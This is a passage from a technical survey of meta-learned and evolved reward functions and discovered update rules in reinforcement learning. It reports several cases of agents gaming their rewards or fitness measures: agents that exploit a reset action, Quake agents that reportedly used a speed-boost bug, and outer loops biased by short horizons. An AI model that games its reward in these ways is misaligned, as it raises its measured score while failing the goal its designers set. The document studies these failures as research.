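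They also trained five simulated bodies to move, with the task's reward arriving only once every 20 steps. Adding the learned intrinsic reward improved performance on four of them and worsened it on the four-legged Ant. When the policy received only the intrinsic reward, it did about as well as with both rewards on three bodies, worse on one and better on one. The reward network had therefore learned enough about the task for its output to replace the task's reward in training the policy.

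In these experiments, Zheng and colleagues trained each reward alongside a single agent. They did not give a finished reward to a new agent, so the results don't show whether it would have helped one.

### A reward that has to serve many lifetimes

Reuse was the aim of Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* They returned to Singh and colleagues' setting, in which each agent starts life untrained and only the reward function passes from one life to the next. The outer loop maximises

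J(η) = 𝔼[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where the sum runs over all the task rewards of a lifetime, which may contain thousands of episodes, and 𝔼 averages over tasks and random starting policies. The policy trains on the intrinsic reward alone.

The reward function is a *recurrent network*, which carries memory from one step to the next. Its input is the history of the agent's life, including the task rewards and the points where episodes ended. The agent's policy takes only the present state as input. If the agent finds something useful in one episode, the reward network can store that information and reward the agent differently in the next. The reward tables of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, gave the same reward for the same situation throughout an agent's life.

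Zheng and colleagues tested the method on four tasks in grid worlds:

| World | Task | Length of a life | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal in one of four rooms; it stays put for life | 200 episodes of up to 100 steps | Visiting new places until the agent finds the goal, then going straight there |
| Random ABC | Choose among three objects whose values are fixed for life | 50 episodes of up to 10 steps | Trying A and C once each, then returning to the better one; avoiding B |
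| Key-Box | Fetch a key, then open one of three boxes | 5,000 episodes of up to 100 steps | Fetching the key, which pays nothing itself, before going to a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | Choose among three objects, two of which swap values every 250 episodes | 1,000 episodes of up to 10 steps | Choosing the best object, and loosening that habit shortly before each swap |

In Random ABC, the value of A is between −1 and 1, that of B between −0.5 and 0, and that of C between 0 and 0.5. On average A is worth 0 and C is worth 0.25, but the better of the two is worth about 0.40. An agent that tries A once gives up 0.25 on average in that episode and gains about 0.15 in each later one, so it recovers the loss within two later episodes. Zheng and colleagues plotted one lifetime in which A was worth 0.2, B −0.5 and C 0.1. The intrinsic reward favoured A in the first episode, whichever of A and C the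 agent had not yet visited in the second, and A from the third onward. The result came close to that of a strategy the researchers wrote by hand as an upper bound.

Key-Box was the hardest of the four for ordinary agents. The objects move to random places before every episode, which gives more than 3 billion possible states, and agents trained on the task's reward never learned to open a box. Agents with the learned reward explored almost as well as possible.

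The most surprising behaviour appeared in the world with swapping values. A few episodes before each swap, the intrinsic reward turned negative for the choice that was still the best one. The policy became more random, and the agent recovered quickly when the values changed. The intrinsic reward worked against the task in those few episodes, but the agent collected more over its lifetime. If the swap did not come after 250 episodes, the same reward would punish a good choice without any benefit, though Zheng and colleagues did not try this.

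### Baselines, and what the reward network needed

Zheng and colleagues compared the learned reward with four alternatives. Two used only the task's reward, one counting returns within an episode and the other over the agent's whole life. The other two added an exploration bonus, either for rarely visited states or for states whose consequences the agent predicted badly. Learning curves averaged over 30 runs show that, in Empty Rooms, agents with the learned reward found and used the goal faster than those with the task's reward or the bonus for rarely visited states. Both exploration bonuses kept drawing agents elsewhere after they had found the goal, because neither bonus reflected the fact that there was only one goal.

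None of the baselines could draw on earlier lifetimes, so they had less experience to learn from. The published settings imply that the reward for Random ABC took about 256 million steps to learn, while a single lifetime lasts at most 500. The comparison shows what a reward can store, but learning a reward first would save no effort for someone who needed to train only one agent.

In one further test, the reward network saw only the current step and not the agent's history. Performance dropped in all four worlds, since a reward without memory can't depend on whether the agent has already tried A. In another, the outer loop counted only the return of the current episode, and performance dropped in every world except Empty Rooms.

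### Knowing what to seek and knowing how to behave

Zheng and colleagues argue that a reward stores knowledge about what to strive for, which should remain useful after changes that make a policy's knowledge of how to act useless. They compared learned rewards with two methods that transfer policies. *MAML* gives each new agent starting weights chosen so that a few updates will adapt them to the task. *RL²* trains a recurrent policy that uses its memory to adapt.

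Under unchanged conditions, RL² did better than the learned reward. RL² and MAML both performed well from the start of a life because their agents already knew how to move around. The agent with only a learned reward started out acting randomly and had to learn to walk to the objects, but it eventually overtook MAML and came close to RL².

The ranking changed when Zheng and colleagues altered the controls in Random ABC. In one version, they reversed left with right and up with down. Agents with the learned reward still learned well, while MAML and RL² did poorly because their policies kept producing the old movements. In another version, agents gained four diagonal moves that had not existed during the search. The learned reward still worked, but the old policies could not use the new actions. Zheng and colleagues explain that the reward depends on where the agent goes, not on the action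 that took it there.

The reward also helped agents that used Q-learning, although the search had used only policy-gradient agents. In the experiments of the previous section, the best reward often compensated for the quirks of one learner. This reward seems less specialised, perhaps because "try A, then C, then return to the better one" is a good strategy for any agent that can learn it in time. Each lifetime in the search also began with a different random policy, so a reward that suited only one starting point would have scored badly.

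The contrast between "what" and "how" is convincing for these tests, but the tests are narrow. The paper describes them as changes in the environment's dynamics, but they changed only the agent's controls, and only in one small room, while the objects kept their usual ranges of value. Changing the controls tests knowledge of how to act, so it is bound to hurt a policy more than a reward. Testing the knowledge in the reward would require changing which objects are valuable. If B became the best object, for example, the learned reward would presumably still steer agents away from it, because B had never been worth visiting in any life during the search.

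The test with reversed controls also puts RL² at a disadvantage. A recurrent policy can observe the results of its own actions, so it might have learned to tell the two sets of controls apart if it had trained on both. Zheng and colleagues do not claim that rewards are generally the best place to store knowledge.

### The bias from looking a few updates ahead

Computing an exact meta-gradient for a lifetime requires tracing the effect of every reward through thousands of policy updates, which takes too much memory and computation. Zheng and colleagues therefore traced the effect through only five updates. In Random ABC, the agent updated its policy every four steps, so five updates covered 20 steps, or a few episodes. In Key-Box, five updates covered 80 steps, which is shorter than the longest possible episode.

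A *lifetime value function*, another recurrent network, partly makes up for this by estimating how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its life. If a reward leads the agent to try object A within the next five updates, the estimate captures the benefit of knowing A's value in all later episodes. The outer loop still misses any effect the reward has on actions beyond the fifth update, so a reward that slowly builds a skill over 50 updates gets almost no credit for the result.

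Even the "lifetime" return gives little weight to distant rewards. The outer discount factor is 0.99, so a reward 500 steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, although a life in Key-Box can last 500,000 steps.

The clearest measurements of the resulting bias come from outside reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) let an outer loop choose a model's step size. Their simplest case resembles a valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Random noise makes the learner bounce between the sides. Reducing the step size stops the bouncing and lowers the error at once, but nearly stops progress along the floor. An outer loop that optimised for the error after one step therefore cut the step size far too early and ended with an error of 63.86. A schedule optimised for the error after 250 steps reached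 4.25, and the best fixed setting reached 42.19. Without the noise, optimising one step ahead worked as well as optimising 250 steps ahead.

Wu and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that learned to read handwritten digits. They used one outer loop to optimize a schedule for the first 100 steps and another to optimize one for 20,000. After 20,000 steps, the training error was more than a thousand times as large with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step schedule.

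These results concern step sizes, which are closely related to rewards. In the bandit's update, α and η appear only as a product, so doubling the intrinsic reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. A reward function can therefore act as a hidden step size for an agent that learns by plain gradient steps, and a short-sighted outer loop might shrink the reward for the same reason.

Random ABC shows another way a short horizon in the outer loop can distort a reward. Trying A lowers the current episode's return by 0.25 on average, and the gain comes in later episodes. An outer loop that counts only the current episode should therefore learn a reward that sends agents to C every time, which fits the result that counting only episode returns hurt performance there.

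Short-horizon bias is a form of gaming the fitness measure. The experimenters want agents that do well over a lifetime, but the outer loop optimises an estimate based on a short window, so it can raise the estimate while making lifetime performance worse. Wu and colleagues point out that improving the outer loop can therefore make the final result worse, since a weak outer loop may happen to get stuck at settings that work well.

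*An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients* (2022) confirmed experimentally that a suitably corrected meta-gradient without truncation has no bias, but found that the variance of the estimates grew rapidly with the length of the window. Noisier estimates have to be averaged over more lifetimes.

A further bias arises if the outer loop uses the agent's own estimate of future returns. *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) studied agents that tune their discount factor as they learn. The tuned factor is usually lower than the one the experimenter uses to judge the agent, so the agent's estimates undervalue the distant future. An outer loop that relies on them therefore favours short-sighted policies, which caused complete failure in a toy problem. The paper's remedy was a separate value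 function for the outer loop, which the lifetime value function of Zheng and colleagues already provides.

### Learning the reward without differentiating through the agent

*Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (Pappalardo, Santos and Ramele, 2024) treats the reward function as a second reinforcement learning agent, whose actions are the rewards it gives the first. The second agent draws each reward from a probability distribution, and an ordinary learning algorithm makes rewards more probable when the first agent goes on to do well at its task. This avoids the meta-gradient, because the method does not need to know how the first agent turns rewards into behaviour.

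Black-box search can need many samples, as the bandit shows. A simple search might try η = 0.2 and η = −0.2. After one update, the agent would pull arm 1 with a chance of 51.2% or 48.8%. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence, at two standard errors, would take about 3,200 pulls at each setting. The meta-gradient method instead uses a formula to calculate the effect of η on the policy. But black-box search needs no second derivatives, and its memory use does not depend on how the first agent learns. Pappalardo and colleagues could therefore use PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm with several refinements, whereas meta-gradient methods typically use simpler updates.

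The tasks come from MetaWorld, a collection of exercises for a simulated robot arm. Three reward functions were each trained on one exercise: reaching a point, closing a door or pressing a button. Training used 50 versions of each exercise, with different positions of the goal or the object, and testing used 50 new ones. The arm's policy did not receive the goal's position as input.

During the search, the outer loop evaluated the reward function with a detailed score that experts had designed for each exercise. The reward network received only a signal of whether the arm had succeeded and how quickly. For instance, success halfway through a 500-step episode gave a signal of 0.65, and an episode without success ended with −0.2.

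Each new policy then had 4,000 steps, or eight episodes, to learn. In all three exercises, policies trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than those trained on the experts' detailed score. Policies trained only on the success signal made little or no progress. In Pappalardo and colleagues' charts, the success rates were as high on new versions as on the old ones.

Eight episodes allowed only two rounds of policy updates, so the experts' score had little time to take effect. By comparison, the simulated bodies in the 2018 experiments trained for a million steps. A learned reward that is ahead after 4,000 steps may not stay ahead with more training, and Pappalardo and colleagues leave longer lifetimes to future work. They ran each learned reward only three times because of the computation required.

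In a harder test, the reward was learned on ten tasks, such as opening a door and closing a drawer, and evaluated on five others, such as closing a door and opening a drawer. It still improved untrained policies on the new tasks, but they succeeded much less often than on the original ten. Like the grid-world reward, it transferred across variations of a familiar goal but less well to new goals.

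Pappalardo and colleagues also replaced the reward with a learned *advantage function*, which judges each action on its own instead of crediting earlier actions for later rewards. This worked slightly better, and the improvement was significant for pressing the button and for the ten original exercises. The search now covers part of the learning rule, which is a step towards replacing the whole rule. They did not compare their method directly with meta-gradients, so it remains uncertain whether it works better in practice.

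### Rewards for agents that finish learning

Much of the theory treats reward learning as a *bilevel* problem, with one optimisation nested inside another. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) evaluates the outer objective at the inner problem's solution, when the agent has finished learning. In theory, this removes the bias of a short window by definition. It also removes much of the reason to search for a reward, since the gain from a learned reward comes from the agent's limits.

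The agents in that theory are still limited by a bonus they receive for acting randomly. In the bandit, if the bonus has weight τ, the best policy pulls arm 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−η/τ)). With τ = 1 and η equal to the true reward of 1, the agent chooses arm 1 only 73% of the time. Setting η to 5 raises this to 99%. The best intrinsic reward therefore exaggerates the true one to offset the randomness.

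Without such a bonus, the problem may not have a definite answer. At η = 0, every policy for choosing between the arms is equally good under the agent's reward, so the fitness depends on which one the agent happens to settle on. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the bilevel problem may need an additional rule to select among equally good policies.

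EXPLORS, a method from *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), starts from the same kind of meta-gradient as the 2018 method but replaces the real learner in the calculation with a simplified one that plans a few steps ahead. The resulting formula does not involve the policy's gradient, so EXPLORS can work with any reinforcement learning agent.

*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) addresses flawed hints from a designer. Adding a hint to the task's reward can teach behaviour that the task's reward alone would not. The method therefore learns how much weight to give each part, for instance with a reward of the form

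r = f(s, a) + φ₂ × (task reward) + φ₃ × (designer's hint)

where f is a learned function of the state and action. If a robot gamed the hint by hovering near a ball instead of kicking it, its task return would suffer, and the outer loop could lower φ₃. Success is not certain, however. For a related bilevel method that learns the weights of shaping rewards, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists no proof that the best policy stays unchanged, which classic reward shaping guarantees.

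### Whether agents exploited the learned rewards

Zheng and colleagues did not test for gaming in either of their studies, and neither did Pappalardo and colleagues. They measured task reward, which shows that a policy does badly but not why. In the 2018 study, for example, the agent did worse on Ant with a learned reward. It may have collected plenty of intrinsic reward in a way that didn't help with the task, or it may have learned badly. The 2020 paper does plot intrinsic and task rewards together over a lifetime in which values swap, but the plot is meant to show how the intrinsic reward prepares the agent for the swap.

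An outer loop that keeps running offers some protection against gaming. If the agent finds a way to collect intrinsic reward at the task's expense, and task reward falls within the window, the meta-gradient will push against the intrinsic reward that caused the drop. This protection ends when the experimenter freezes the reward function. A recurrent reward network can still respond to falling task reward after that, but only in ways that raised task reward during the search.

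*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used human feedback to repair reward functions, then trained new policies on them. Most of these policies still performed well, but in a glucose-monitoring task performance deteriorated when the new policy trained for much longer than policies had during the repair. The paper recommends training for the same number of steps as in the repair. Meta-learned rewards may have the same weakness, since the outer loop trains them only on lifetimes of a certain length.

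The most direct evidence comes from a reward found by evolutionary search, not by gradient. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* describes a search over twelve numbers that set an agent's drives to see new views, pick things up, drop them and open doors. Each drive builds up a need, and the agent's reward is the fall in its total need. With the winning reward, all 20 agents learned to fetch a key and pass through a locked door. When new agents trained in the same world with an extra action that set every need to zero without penalty, only 4 of 20 learned the task. Average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents that had only the task's reward, while average intrinsic return rose slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode.

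Reward rose as fitness collapsed, so this meets the definition of gaming. But late in training the agents used the reset on only about 8% of their steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random. A single reset early in an episode collects nearly all the available intrinsic reward, and after that the searched reward could do little to guide the agent to the key.

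## Evolving rewards in populations of game-playing agents

In *population-based training*, many agents learn at the same time, each with its own settings. Periodically, a weak agent copies the parameters of a strong one and continues learning with slightly changed settings. If these settings include the weights of an internal reward, the reward evolves while the agents learn. Unlike most evolutionary searches, this method does not train new agents for every candidate reward, and unlike meta-gradient methods, it does not need access to the internals of the agent's update. In the experiments below, the agents also play with and against each other, so an agent's fitness depends on the other agents in the population.

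### Learners that copy each other

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, illustrate the method with a toy problem. Two learners should maximise

Q = 1.2 − (x² + y²)

but they can only read off the value of Q. For their updates, they follow the gradient of a substitute, 1.2 − (h₁x² + h₂y²), where h₁ and h₂ are adjustable settings. Both start at x = y = 0.9. A learner with settings (1, 0) brings x to zero but never moves y, so it gets stuck at Q = 0.39. A learner with settings (0, 1) gets stuck at the same value. In population-based training, the learner with the lower Q copies the other's position every four steps and then slightly changes its direction of learning. Together they reach the maximum of 1.2, and most of the gain comes from the copying.

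When a weaker agent copies a stronger one, it inherits everything the stronger agent has learned, a Lamarckian inheritance that Ackley and Littman excluded from their simulated world. Because no agent starts over, the search produces a schedule of settings for successive stages of learning. Jaderberg and colleagues tested whether the schedule mattered, using settings such as the learning rate. Agents trained throughout with the final values did worse than agents whose values changed during training. An evolved reward may likewise suit a skilled agent but be of little use to a beginner.

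The method is also prone to short-horizon bias because it greedily copies whichever agent is doing best at the moment. Populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and often poorer results, while 20 to 40 agents were usually enough.

### Thirteen rewards for Capture the Flag

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) applied the method to a team game in the first-person shooter Quake III Arena. They trained 30 agents in matches of two against two. A team scores by taking the flag from the opponents' base and carrying it home while its own flag is safe there. Players can tag opponents, which sends them back to their base and makes them drop any flag they are carrying. The team with more captures after five minutes wins. Each match used a randomly generated map, and the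 agents saw only the pixels on their screens.

Agents whose only reward was the result of the match learned nothing. A match lasts 4,500 steps and the discount factor was 0.99, so even one minute before the end, the value of a win had shrunk to about a ten-thousandth. The agents therefore received an internal reward for each of 13 events:

| Event | Sign of the evolving weight | Points in the original game |
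|---|---|---|
| The agent captures / picks up / returns a flag | + | 6 / 1 / 1 |
| Its teammate captures / picks up / returns a flag | + | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| The opponents capture / pick up / return a flag | − | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| The agent tags an opponent with / without the flag | + | 2 / 1 |
| An opponent tags the agent with / without the flag | − | 0 / 0 |

The initial weights had random sizes between 0.1 and 10. When one agent copied another, each weight had a 5% chance of rising or falling by 20%. Four rises double a weight, but these changes can never turn a reward into a penalty. The researchers had therefore chosen in advance which events were good and which were bad, and evolution adjusted only how much each one mattered.

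The outer loop selected only for winning. It estimated each agent's strength with an *Elo rating*, the system that chess players use. A team's rating is the sum of its players' ratings, and if D is the blue team's rating minus the red team's,

P(blue wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

From time to time, the program compared two agents by estimating how a team of two copies of one would do against two copies of the other. The threshold for copying was a 70% win probability, or a gap of about 74 points between the two agents. After an agent's settings changed, it played 1,000 games before they could change again.

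Early in training, the agents had a large weight on picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opposing capture both doubled. The preprint plots the history of only these three of the 13 weights. The agents also defended their base more often towards the end, which is consistent with the larger penalty. The change makes sense because a beginner has to discover the flag first, and defence matters more once the opponents have learned to score.

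In *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) saw a similar shift in simulated two-a-side soccer. They gave each kind of reward its own weight and discount factor, and let both evolve in a population of 32 agents. The agents began with frequent rewards for individual actions over short horizons and moved towards the reward for the match itself over longer horizons. Their play changed from chasing the ball to coordinating with a teammate.

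### What evolved rewards added, and how people fared

Jaderberg and colleagues trained two populations of Capture the Flag agents that differed only in their rewards. One learned from the original game's points and the other from evolving reward weights, and both used a simpler network than the best agent. They tested both populations on a variant without opponents, which neither had trained on. A pair trained on the original points scored 14 flags per match, the same as the scripted players that came with the game. A pair with evolved rewards scored 23. The full agent, whose network works on a fast and a slow timescale, scored 37, so the better network added more than the evolved rewards did.

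Part of the gain from 14 to 23 may come from covering more events rather than from evolution. The original points leave out seven of the 13 events, including every setback, while the evolving weights covered all 13 from the start. A population with random but fixed weights would have separated the effect of coverage from that of evolution, but the published comparisons do not include one. No one trained new agents on the final weights either, so it is unknown whether they would work as a reward function on their own.

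In a tournament with 40 people who had experience of such games, two humans captured 16 fewer flags per match than two of the full agents. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then in just 5% of matches. The agents responded to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds on average, against 559 for the humans, and 80% of their tags hit, against 48%. When the researchers reduced the agents' accuracy to human levels, the agents still won more often than people did. In *Capture the Flag*, a post that accompanied the paper's publication in *Science*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) also report that strong human players won 21% of their games against agents trained with a delay of 267 milliseconds.

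Selection for winning gives some protection against agents that game their reward, as does a meta-gradient that keeps running. An agent might, for instance, game its reward by rushing for the enemy flag and leaving its own base undefended. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report whether any agents did this.

Selection offers no such protection against tricks that help a team win. The researchers anticipated one and rotated the indoor maps at random so that agents could not navigate by the painted sky. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the agents found another, a bug that gave a speed boost when they shot a teammate in the back. If the report is right, this is a mild case of gaming the fitness measure, although many human players would consider it skill.

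### Rewards for other players' apples

Teammates all benefit from winning a match, but in a *social dilemma* each player gains by being selfish, and everyone loses if all of them are. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) tested whether evolved rewards could lead agents to cooperate in two such dilemmas. In both games, five players collect apples on a grid for 1,000 steps, and each apple is worth 1.

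In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if someone cleans a river some distance from the orchard, and cleaning earns no reward. In *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and not at all once a patch is bare, so players who pick as fast as they can destroy the orchard. Players can also tag each other. The tagger loses 1 point and the victim loses 50, so players can use tagging to punish selfishness.

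Suppose one player spends time cleaning, which makes ten more apples grow, and the five players share them equally. The cleaner gets two of these apples but could have picked four in the time it spent cleaning, so it loses two overall, even though the group gains at least six.

Each agent's reward was its own apples plus an intrinsic reward u, which a small inherited network computed from the recent income of all five players:

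u = v₁ max(0, w₁·f + b₁) + v₂ max(0, w₂·f + b₂)

Here f lists the five incomes, with the agent's own first, and evolution set the 14 numbers in v, w and b. Each apple added 1 to a player's recent income, and this amount shrank by 2.5% per step, halving in about 27 steps. Mutation could add or subtract 0.1, so these weights could change sign, unlike those in Capture the Flag. The policy learned from every batch of play, while the reward network changed more slowly, only through copying and mutation.

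A player rewarded for the others' recent income has an immediate reason to clean, without having to wait for the benefit to reach its own score. Whether such a reward survived selection depended on how Wang and colleagues set up the population of 50 agents.

### Who plays with whom, and who shares a reward

| Who plays together | Reward network | Group's apples in Cleanup | Group's apples in Harvest |
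|---|---|---|---|
| Random players | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Random players | One per agent, selected for the agent's own score | No better | Moderately better |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | None | About 0 | About 400 |
| Players of similar cooperativeness | One per agent, selected for the agent's own score | Very high | Very high |
| Random players | One for all five, selected for the group's score | Very high | Very high |

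The score of 400 in Harvest is what a group gets when everyone picks as quickly as possible.

With random partners and separate reward networks, evolution favoured selfish rewards because population-based training copies whoever has the higher score. In the cleaning example, the cleaner ends up four apples behind each player who stayed in the orchard. That gap would remain even if cleaning made a hundred apples grow instead of ten, since the cleaner would gain 16 apples and the others 20 each. Training can therefore eliminate a cooperative reward even when cooperating leaves a player better off.

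In Harvest, agents with separate reward networks also tagged each other more than agents that shared one, which lowered their scores further. Wang and colleagues do not report how cooperative agents did in individual matches with selfish ones, so the evidence that selfish agents exploited them comes from the outcome of selection.

Grouping agents by cooperativeness prevents this exploitation, because cleaners then share their apples with other cleaners. Grouping did not help agents without a reward network, which had no intrinsic reward for the others' income. The method also needs an accurate measure of cooperativeness. In Cleanup, the measure was the number of steps an agent had spent cleaning in its last game. An agent might have been matched with better partners by making cleaning moves that removed no waste, though Wang and colleagues do not report this.

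The other solution was to evolve the reward networks as a separate population. In each game, all five players received the same randomly drawn reward network, so none could gain an advantage by having a more selfish reward. The network's fitness was the group's total score, while the policies still competed on their individual scores. Each network also had to work with many different policies. With this arrangement, randomly matched agents did as well as both agents grouped by cooperativeness and agents from earlier research with a hand-designed dislike of inequality.

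Different rewards evolved in the two games. In Cleanup, one of the two output weights evolved to nearly zero, leaving roughly a reward for other players' income. In Harvest, both weights were large and had opposite signs. Such a network can reward income up to a point and penalise it beyond that. For example, with max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 10), a total income of 10 gives a reward of 10, but an income of 15 gives only 5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Harvest needed the more complex reward to keep players from overexploiting the apples.

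Whether an altruistic agent is gaming its reward depends on whether fitness means its own score or the group's. An agent that cleans while others eat raises its reward but lowers its own score, which fits the definition of gaming if fitness is individual. If fitness is the group's score, the reward was selected because it produces this behaviour.

### Good against whom?

Fitness in these populations is relative. *Coevolutionary intransitivity in games* calls such fitness subjective, as opposed to an objective measure of quality.

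 That analysis, from 2015, suggests that a population can go round in circles when the two measures disagree.

Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest example. In a population with one rock player, one paper player and eight scissors players, rock wins eight of its nine pairings and paper wins one. Copying the winner fills the population with rock, and then paper wins the most pairings. The most successful player looks like an improvement at every stage, but no player is getting better at the game. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) warns that Elo ratings cannot predict results in cyclic games, and that many copies of a beaten agent inflate the rating of the agent that beats it. Population-based training routinely produces such copies. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), ten copies of an agent B reduce the predicted chance that A beats C to 63%, when the true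 figure is 90%.

Liu and colleagues found a cycle among their trained soccer teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. A reward that had produced team A would look good or bad depending on whether the team played B or C. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that researchers consider chess and Go mostly transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A usually beats C, while players of StarCraft II and Dota 2 encounter cycles.

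Even without cycles, a rising win rate may only mean that the opponents have become worse. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes two checks: playing each generation against opponents from earlier generations, and playing it against opponents that evolved in separate runs. *Sample Factory* (2020) made the second kind of comparison in a shooter game, where population-based training also mutated the reward weights. In 100 matches against the best agent trained on scripted opponents, the best agent trained against other learners won 78, drew 19 and lost 3. The agent trained on scripted opponents had become too specialised in beating one type of opponent.

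The Capture the Flag agents passed a similar check in the tournament with people. But two professional games testers found a weakness by practising on one fixed, complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours they won consistently, by mapping the agents' preferred routes and coordinating their own captures to avoid them. When the map changed every game, the testers won only 25% of matches, even after twelve hours of practice. The agents had trained on varied maps against opponents that did not study their habits, so selection put little pressure on them to vary their routes.

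Wang and colleagues did not test their cooperative rewards in a comparable way. In every game with a shared reward network, all five players had the same intrinsic reward, so no group included a player with a selfish one. Such a player could leave the cleaning to the other four, who would have no reason to stop because they would still be rewarded for its income.

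## Update rules discovered by machine

Population-based training tuned the weights of a reward and settings such as the learning rate, but people wrote the update rule, the formula by which the agents learned. In another group of experiments, the outer loop searches for this rule while the task's reward stays fixed.

An update rule determines what an agent predicts and how it learns from its predictions. A Q-learning agent, for example, predicts returns and corrects each prediction using its estimate for the next state, a method called *bootstrapping*. An outer loop can learn both parts of the rule, so that no person has to specify them.

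These experiments measure fitness by the return that trained agents earn in the task's own reward, so reward and fitness can't diverge as they did for the agents that gave up mating. But a rule that works well in the environments used for the search may still work badly in those where people later apply it.

### A loss function that replaces the reward

In *Evolved Policy Gradients*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2018) evolved a *loss function*, the quantity that an agent's training pushes down. A neural network computed the loss from the agent's last 512 or 1,024 steps. In each of 5,000 rounds, the outer loop made 64 randomly altered copies of the network's weights φ and trained four new agents with each copy. It then moved φ towards the alterations whose agents ended up with high returns:

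φ ← φ + δ · (1/Vσ) · Σ F(φ + σεᵥ) εᵥ

Here V is the number of copies, εᵥ is a random direction, σ is the size of the alteration, δ is the step size and F is the average final return. This method, called *evolution strategies*, needs no derivative of the agent's learning.

In most of the tests, the loss network did not receive the task's reward. It evaluated the agent's behaviour from perceptions and actions, much as Ackley and Littman's evaluation networks did from perceptions alone. Agents trained with it still learned to hop, walk and reach faster than agents trained with PPO on the reward. Houthooft and colleagues point out that PPO has trouble with the small batches of experience used in these tests, so the comparison favours the evolved loss.

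The loss also transferred to a new direction of movement. During the search, a four-legged agent only had to reach goals on its right. New agents trained on the same loss quickly learned to reach goals on the left, while agents trained with MAML and RL² at first walked the wrong way. However, the loss network received the goal's position as an input, so it did not have to infer that the goal had moved.

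The evolved loss transferred badly to longer training. The search trained hopping agents for 128 updates, and when new agents continued to 1,536, their returns declined and eventually crashed. Starting the agents in the search from partly trained policies solved this. If the loss kept falling during the crash, the agents were in effect gaming it, but the published curves show returns and not the loss. The survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that the method works only for a small family of tasks at a time.

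### How Learned Policy Gradient updates an agent

*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) introduced Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), an update rule meant to work on many kinds of tasks. The outer loop was also meant to find its own substitute for value estimates such as Q.

The agent's network outputs a policy π and a vector y of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nobody decides in advance what y represents. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, describe it as a generalisation of the usual value function.

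After every 20 steps, a second network, which is the update rule, reads the agent's recent experience backwards from the last step to the first. For each step it receives the reward, a signal for the end of an episode, the discount factor, the probability that the agent had given to the action it took, and the predictions y for the states before and after the step. It returns a number π̂ and a target vector ŷ. The agent then changes its weights θ by

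Δθ ∝ ∇ log π(a | s) · π̂ − α_y ∇ KL(y(s) ‖ ŷ)

A positive π̂ makes the action more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, so the second term moves the agent's prediction towards the target, and the constant α_y sets how strongly.

Only π̂ acts on the policy, so the predictions have no influence on behaviour until the rule uses them to calculate π̂. One of the training environments shows why this is necessary. The agent's first action determines whether it receives +1 or −1 at the end of the episode, up to 50 steps later, so the batch of 20 steps that includes this action may contain no reward. The rule can then tell whether the action was good only from the predictions, and only if the agent has learned to predict different things on the way to +1 and on the way to −1. This information has to travel back from the reward over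 many episodes, one batch at a time.

The rule never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so it can train agents with any kind of input and any number of actions. This also makes it harder for the rule to memorise a particular environment.

### What the outer loop maximised

The outer loop searches for the weights η of the update rule that maximise 𝔼[G], where G is the expected return of the agent's policy at the end of its lifetime and 𝔼 is the average over environments and random starting agents. Because memory was limited, Oh and colleagues calculated the meta-gradient through only five updates at a time, moving this window along the agent's lifetime. This also favoured rules that improved the agent quickly.

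Each update used 1,280 steps of experience, so the longest lifetimes, of 30 million steps, contained more than 23,000 updates. Such a short window exposes the rule to the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues measured, but the paper doesn't test how much that bias mattered. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites later work in which evolution often found better rules than meta-gradients did.

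A random initial rule easily ruins the agents it trains, and the search was unstable. To steady it, Oh and colleagues added four terms to the objective:

β₀ H(π) + β₁ H(y) − β₂ π̂² − β₃ ‖ŷ‖²

H is *entropy*, which is high when probabilities are spread out, so the first two terms favour rules that keep the policy and the predictions from becoming too certain. The other two penalise large outputs, which would change the agent too abruptly. The program also chose each agent's learning rate based on what had worked in that environment before, and restarted any lifetime in which the policy had stopped varying its actions. Removing the entropy term for y or the penalties on large outputs, or using fixed learning rates, made the search much less stable.

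The full search simulated 960 lifetimes in parallel for about ten billion steps. It took about a day on 16 cores of Google's specialised chips.

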